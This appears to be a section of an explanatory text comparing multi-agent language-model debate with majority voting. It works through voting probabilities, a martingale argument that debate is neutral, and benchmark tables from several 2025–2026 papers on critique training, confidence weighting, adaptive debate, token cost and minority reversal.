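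An automatic classifier labelled about a fifth of the arguments as fallacious, but listeners still changed their rating after 54% to 79% of these, depending on the model and conditions. Only a comparison with sound arguments could show whether the fallacies helped to persuade listeners.

The Ship of Theseus results are compatible with those from Music Lab, because the two sets of agents had different information. Music Lab agents saw a running total of everyone's choices, so an early lead could build on itself. Agents discussing the ship met one peer at a time and could not see which side was ahead.

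Agents may also converge because they share inclinations. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had models discuss how much money to give a project. He found a tendency to seek consensus, but also caution about spending and concern about ethics. Cautious agents could all move towards a smaller grant without influencing one another. Cau and colleagues compared their populations with simulated agents whose opinions moved at random, which rules out chance but not a shared inclination. To test for that, they would have to let each agent reconsider the statement alone, as Hao and colleagues did with exam questions.

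## Whether debate adds anything to a vote

A company that runs several agents on one question can let them answer separately and take the majority vote, which is cheaper than having them debate. Debate is worth the extra cost only if it does better than the vote.

### What voting gains

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

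10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683.

The vote of five agents is therefore right 68.3% of the time, although no single agent does better than 60%. With 21 such agents, the figure would be about 83%. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, voting would lower accuracy, and a vote of five would be right 31.7% of the time.

With more than two options, the correct answer can win without half of the votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group will almost always choose the correct answer, as long as it is the one each agent is most likely to give. Their lower bound on the vote's accuracy is weak for small groups. For five agents that are each 60% likely to be right on a two-option question, it is only 9.5%.

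The gain also depends on the agents making different mistakes. Five perfect copies always agree, so their vote stays at 60%. If five agents give identical answers to half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, their vote is right 64.1% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this loss as an effective number of agents,

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

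where *N* is the real number and ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers. In this example ρ is 0.5, so five agents are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth slightly less than 2.

Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where a wrong answer is tempting. Its average accuracy is again 60%. A vote of five copies raises accuracy to 99.1% on the first half but lowers it to 16.3% on the second, for an average of 57.7%.

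### The argument that debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues argue that the vote at the end of a debate produces most of the gain that other researchers credit to the exchange of messages. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent's belief consists of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. (Statisticians call the distribution behind this rule a Dirichlet distribution.)
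2. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it.
3. The agents whose answers it reads, itself included, are on average exactly as likely to be right as it is.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads five answers, its own and those of four peers. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three are correct and two are wrong. With that split, its counts become 6 and 4, and its belief is still 0.6.

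In a single debate, the belief rises to 0.7 if four of the five answers are correct and falls to 0.4 if only one is. These changes cancel out on average, so the belief is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. If all three premises hold, an agent is no more likely to be right after a debate than before it.

The third premise holds when the agents are identical and all read one another. It fails when they differ in ability, but the conclusion still holds for the group as a whole. Suppose one agent has counts of 4 and 1 (a belief of 0.8) and another has 2 and 3 (a belief of 0.4). After they read both answers, their expected beliefs are 0.74 and 0.46. The weaker agent gains as much as the stronger one loses, so the average is still 0.6.

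The theorem describes how often each agent is right, not how often the final vote is. In the first example, all five agents hold the same counts after one round, so they are more likely to be wrong at the same time. Averaged over all possible outcomes of that round, a second vote would be right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a vote on the first answers. If the model is accurate, debate therefore makes the vote slightly worse.

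### Debate against voting on standard tests

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods using five agents that ran on small open models from 2024. The table shows the accuracy of a vote on the agents' first answers and of a vote taken after two rounds of decentralised debate.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Llama3.1-8B, vote | Llama3.1-8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
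| School mathematics | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Medicine | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Completing a text | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Common sense | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

Voting scored higher on average with both models, largely because of the first two rows. On the other five sets, debate scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than voting with Qwen and 1.4 lower with Llama. These sets have between 126 and 300 questions each, so chance could explain many of the differences. Voting probably works well for arithmetic because agents that make mistakes at different steps rarely reach the same wrong number.

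Stronger models narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and debate 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within about a percentage point of the vote on all four sets tested. Debate scored higher than the vote, 84.2% to 82.4%, when Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, for the medical questions. With a different set of roles on school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 80.3%.

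Earlier papers reported that debate beat voting, but some of that advantage may have come from how they extracted the agents' answers. A program has to find the final answer in each agent's text, and it can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the school mathematics questions as Du and colleagues had, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they required every agent to put its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%.

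The tests support the martingale less well than they support voting. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat across rounds. With Qwen, it moved by about one point or less on four of the seven sets between rounds 1 and 5, but it fell by about 5 points on each of the first two sets in the table and by 9 on formal logic. The series also leaves out the first answers. A lone Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while debating agents averaged only 54.0% in round 1. Debate seems to have lowered accuracy substantially on these questions, which the theorem doesn't predict.

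### What the counting model leaves out

The second premise gives every message the same weight, so a sound critique counts no more than a bare answer. In the outage example, agent D's time-server record would add one to the count for "not the vendor", and so would a message that said only "I agree with B".

The model leaves out the content of messages. This is partly realistic, since Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents mostly went by how many peers gave each answer. But content can also mislead or help agents. The same GPT-4o agents followed a false argument more often than empty text, and Pecher found that replacing critiques with irrelevant information removed the benefit of debate.

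In the model, agents also make poor use of the answers they read. An agent that knew its four peers were as reliable as itself would always adopt the majority answer, which would raise its accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. No procedure can do better if the agents have only five independent, equally reliable answers to a two-option question, so debate without reasons can at best match the vote.

Two variants that Choi and colleagues designed fit this limit. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Each raised Qwen's average to 76.3% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but just below the 76.9% for a plain vote.

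A third variant used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers, which raised the average to as high as 83.6%. Nobody could use this method in practice, but it shows how much agents could gain by recognising correct answers.

### Training agents to judge critiques

Two replies from January 2026 add information that the counting model lacks. Liu and colleagues add a term for what they call *private critique*, an agent's own assessment of the arguments it has read. In each round, the agent adds counts for its peers' answers, as before, and also distributes *m* further counts according to its own assessment. The critique has an *advantage*

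δ = (counts it is expected to give the correct answer) − *m* × *p*,

where *p* is the agent's current belief in the correct answer. If δ is zero, the belief is a martingale again. If δ is positive, the belief rises on average by δ divided by the new total of all counts.

The agent in the earlier example has counts of 3 and 2. If its private critique adds 1.6 to the correct answer and 0.4 to the wrong one, then *m* is 2 and δ is 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. The agents' five answers add 3 and 2 as before, so the total is 12 and the belief rises from 0.6 to 7.6/12, or about 0.633. With the same advantage in the next round, the belief would rise by only about 0.021, because the total would be 19. Later rounds therefore raise the belief less and less. The agents' answers also become more alike, so the vote gains less from having several of them.

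The theorem does not establish that real agents have a positive δ. An agent that finds bad arguments more convincing than good ones has a negative δ and gets worse with debate. Liu and colleagues therefore trained models to judge arguments. A model solves a mathematics problem several times, and the training program picks two of its solutions. In one version, these are solutions with the most common and second most common answers. The model is then shown one solution as its own earlier answer and the other as a peer's. It is instructed to find where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps, and either defend its answer or switch. Training rewards it only if the final answer is correct.

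The table compares these models with models trained the same way but only on single answers. Five agents answered problems from four mathematics tests and debated for one round. The figures are averages over the four tests.

| Model | Ordinary training, vote | Ordinary training, debate | Debate training, vote | Debate training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
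| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

For the largest model, debate training raised debate's advantage over voting from −0.6 to 4.9 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, the training also raised the average margin of beneficial over harmful revisions from 2.0 to 7.2 points. These results are encouraging, but the averages give each of two 30-problem competition tests as much weight as a 500-problem test. On the 500-problem test, debate gained 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B and lost 1.1 for Qwen3-4B.

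A larger vote did better still. Liu and colleagues also took majority votes over 32 separate answers to each question on the three small tests and four on the large one. Qwen3-8B with debate training averaged 65.0% this way, compared with 61.6% for five debating agents. The comparison is rough because 32 answers take more computation than the ten in a one-round debate, and the two evaluations used different software. It still suggests that a designer with spare computing power should consider collecting more votes before adding a debate.

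The training improved the critiques, but they remained weak. Another model scored critiques by Qwen3-4B on whether they found the real conflict, were correct and specific, and led to a sensible decision. The average rose from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 9. The skill carried over only weakly to other subjects. On four tests of common sense, medicine and similar subjects, debate raised the vote's score by 0.2 to 0.5 points for models trained to debate and lowered it by 1.2 points for the others.

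### Weighting answers by confidence

The other reply is to let agents say how sure they are. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have every agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. In their model, more confident answers add more to the counts. They prove that, for identical agents that all read one another, belief in the correct answer rises on average if confidence correlates with correctness.

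Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads three correct answers, each with a weight of 0.8, and two wrong ones, each with a weight of 0.5. The counts become 5.4 and 3, and its belief in the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.64. If the weights were swapped, its belief would fall to 0.56. Language models often sound sure when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to give confidence scores that match their accuracy and to use their peers' scores when revising.

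They also changed how a debate begins. Their system draws ten first answers and keeps five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the correct answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But it also discards repeated answers, which a vote relies on. If seven of the ten answers are correct and the other three are wrong and all different, the correct answer easily wins a plain vote. The system would keep all three wrong answers and only two of the correct ones.

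The table gives averages over six test sets, with five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The best versions beat the vote by 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from training, which the voting agents didn't have. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to pick the best answer without confidence scores. It too started from varied first answers, and it averaged 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama, so the confidence scores seem to add something. But their main comparison doesn't include a vote weighted by the same scores, so it doesn't show whether agents that can report their confidence accurately still need to debate.

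The evidence for variety is weaker. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from ordinary debate, but it is only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Variety therefore explains less than 1% of the differences in gain. Such small correlations are significant because the analysis covers more than 26,000 questions.

### Conditions for beating a vote

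Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, try to reconcile the martingale with a more optimistic theorem that Hu, Tan and colleagues published in 2025. The optimistic theorem treats debate as a search for a hidden idea behind the question, such as the right method for solving it. It says that a debate is more likely to end in the correct answer than a vote on the first answers if two main conditions hold, along with some technical ones:

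- At least one agent starts with a *correct seed*, a response that fits the true idea better than any false one.
- Once the hidden idea is fixed, an agent's next response doesn't depend on anything else in the question or the debate.

The seed breaks the symmetry that makes debate neutral, because it carries more information than a bare answer. Suppose four agents each give a wrong answer that makes the wrong conclusion 1.5 times as likely relative to the right one. Together they favour the wrong conclusion by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. If a fifth agent has a record that favours the right conclusion by 10 to 1, combining all the evidence gives the right conclusion a probability of about 66%, even though it would lose a vote by four to one.

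A seed does not guarantee that the group will reach the right answer. If the fifth agent's record favoured the right conclusion by only 3 to 1, the four wrong answers would still prevail. The second condition is also demanding, because agents violate it when they copy their peers' answers or wording. The theorem therefore does not cover conformity, one of the main ways real debates go wrong.

Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should debate only when a correction is likely. In their system, LASE, a lead agent first answers alone. The system then checks the probabilities the model assigned to the words of that answer. If they indicate high confidence, the answer stands. If not, a second agent criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If confidence is still low, a third agent gives hints, and a fourth, acting as an expert, may follow. Only the leader decides on an answer.

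The signal of doubt helped predict whether an answer was right. Across 2,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, models from 2024 and 2025, the most confident were right 85.5% of the time and the least confident 50.9%. The table compares four methods on 500 mathematics problems. The vote used seven answers, and the ordinary debate had three agents and two rounds.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama-3-8B |
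|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 73.0% | 25.7% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 73.8% | 31.8% |
| Ordinary debate | 74.8% | 73.8% | 24.1% |
| LASE | 87.2% | 74.2% | 32.9% |

LASE solved two to six more problems out of 500 than the vote did, so the two are about equally accurate. Its main advantage is using less text. With Gemini, it used about 1,100 tokens per problem (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for ordinary debate. When Yoa and colleagues ran LASE five times and took a vote, accuracy rose to 88.0% with about as many tokens as the ordinary vote, which suggests that debate and voting can be usefully combined.

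It is less clear that the critics caused the improvement. Yoa and colleagues don't compare LASE with a leader that retries its doubtful problems, or with a vote held only on those problems. The marking may also have rejected some correct answers, since GPT-4.1 mini scored 73.0% on this mixed set but 79.8% on a set of only the hardest problems.

LASE typically fails in one of two ways. Either the leader is confident in a wrong answer, so no critic reviews it, or the critic finds the real flaw and the leader acknowledges it but still can't produce a correct solution. The second failure limits every form of debate, because a critique can only help an agent that can act on it.

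### What debate costs

When each agent in a debate reads every other agent's message, *n* agents read a total of *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round, whereas agents that only vote read none. The total is 20 for five agents and 90 for ten.

The accuracy gained from ordinary debate can sometimes justify the extra tokens. On the set of hardest problems, GPT-4.1 mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with a vote among seven answers. Debate used about 29,100 tokens per problem and the vote 11,700. A single answer took about 1,600, so the debate's tokens would have been enough for a vote among 18 answers. It is unknown whether that larger vote would have closed the 1.7-point gap.

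Like a vote on first answers, having agents correct themselves alone takes less computation than debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares this self-correction with debate to test whether debating agents gain from their peers' messages or only from a second attempt. In Hao and colleagues' study of GPT-4o, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after full debate and after the agents had reconsidered alone, but debate used 57% more tokens.

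These comparisons all use questions with short answers that can be counted. Agents writing a report or a plan will rarely produce identical texts, so a simple vote won't work. Choi and colleagues tried debate on news summaries and found that the best agent's score changed little from round to round, though they used only 30 articles.

### When a minority should prevail

A majority vote gives every agent the same weight, which is a mistake if some are much more reliable than others. For independent agents and a question with two equally likely answers, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Five agreeing agents that are each right 60% of the time have combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so if the first agent disagrees with them, its answer is more likely to be right.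 A sixth agent agreeing with the five would raise their odds to about 11.4 to 1, making their answer the more likely one.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and minority answers are usually wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the minority was right in about a quarter of split votes, so reversing every majority would lose far more correct answers than it gained. The paper instead uses a classifier to decide which majorities to reverse. Its reversals were right 81.2% of the time, so at most about 19 of every 100 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

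The overall benefit depends on how often the classifier overturns the majority. Suppose a group splits on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the minority is right on 50 of those 200. A classifier that reversed 16 splits and got about 13 right would replace at most 3 correct answers with wrong ones, which raises accuracy by at least one percentage point. A classifier with the same success rate that reversed 48 splits would add at least three points. A high success rate alone doesn't show how many correct minorities the classifier missed.

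Another method from 2026 audits the points where the agents' reasoning diverges, which are much like the crux in Jiang and colleagues' protocol. If five agents split three to two over the vendor because they disagree about the log's clock, an auditor who settles that disagreement can decide the case regardless of how the agents voted.

A classifier has to learn from past split votes with known answers, and it may do badly on new kinds of question. An audit doesn't need such a record, but the auditor must be able to judge the disputed step, as a weaker judge must when it decides a debate. Neither approach helps when all the agents make the same mistake, because there is no minority to side with and no point at which their reasoning diverges.
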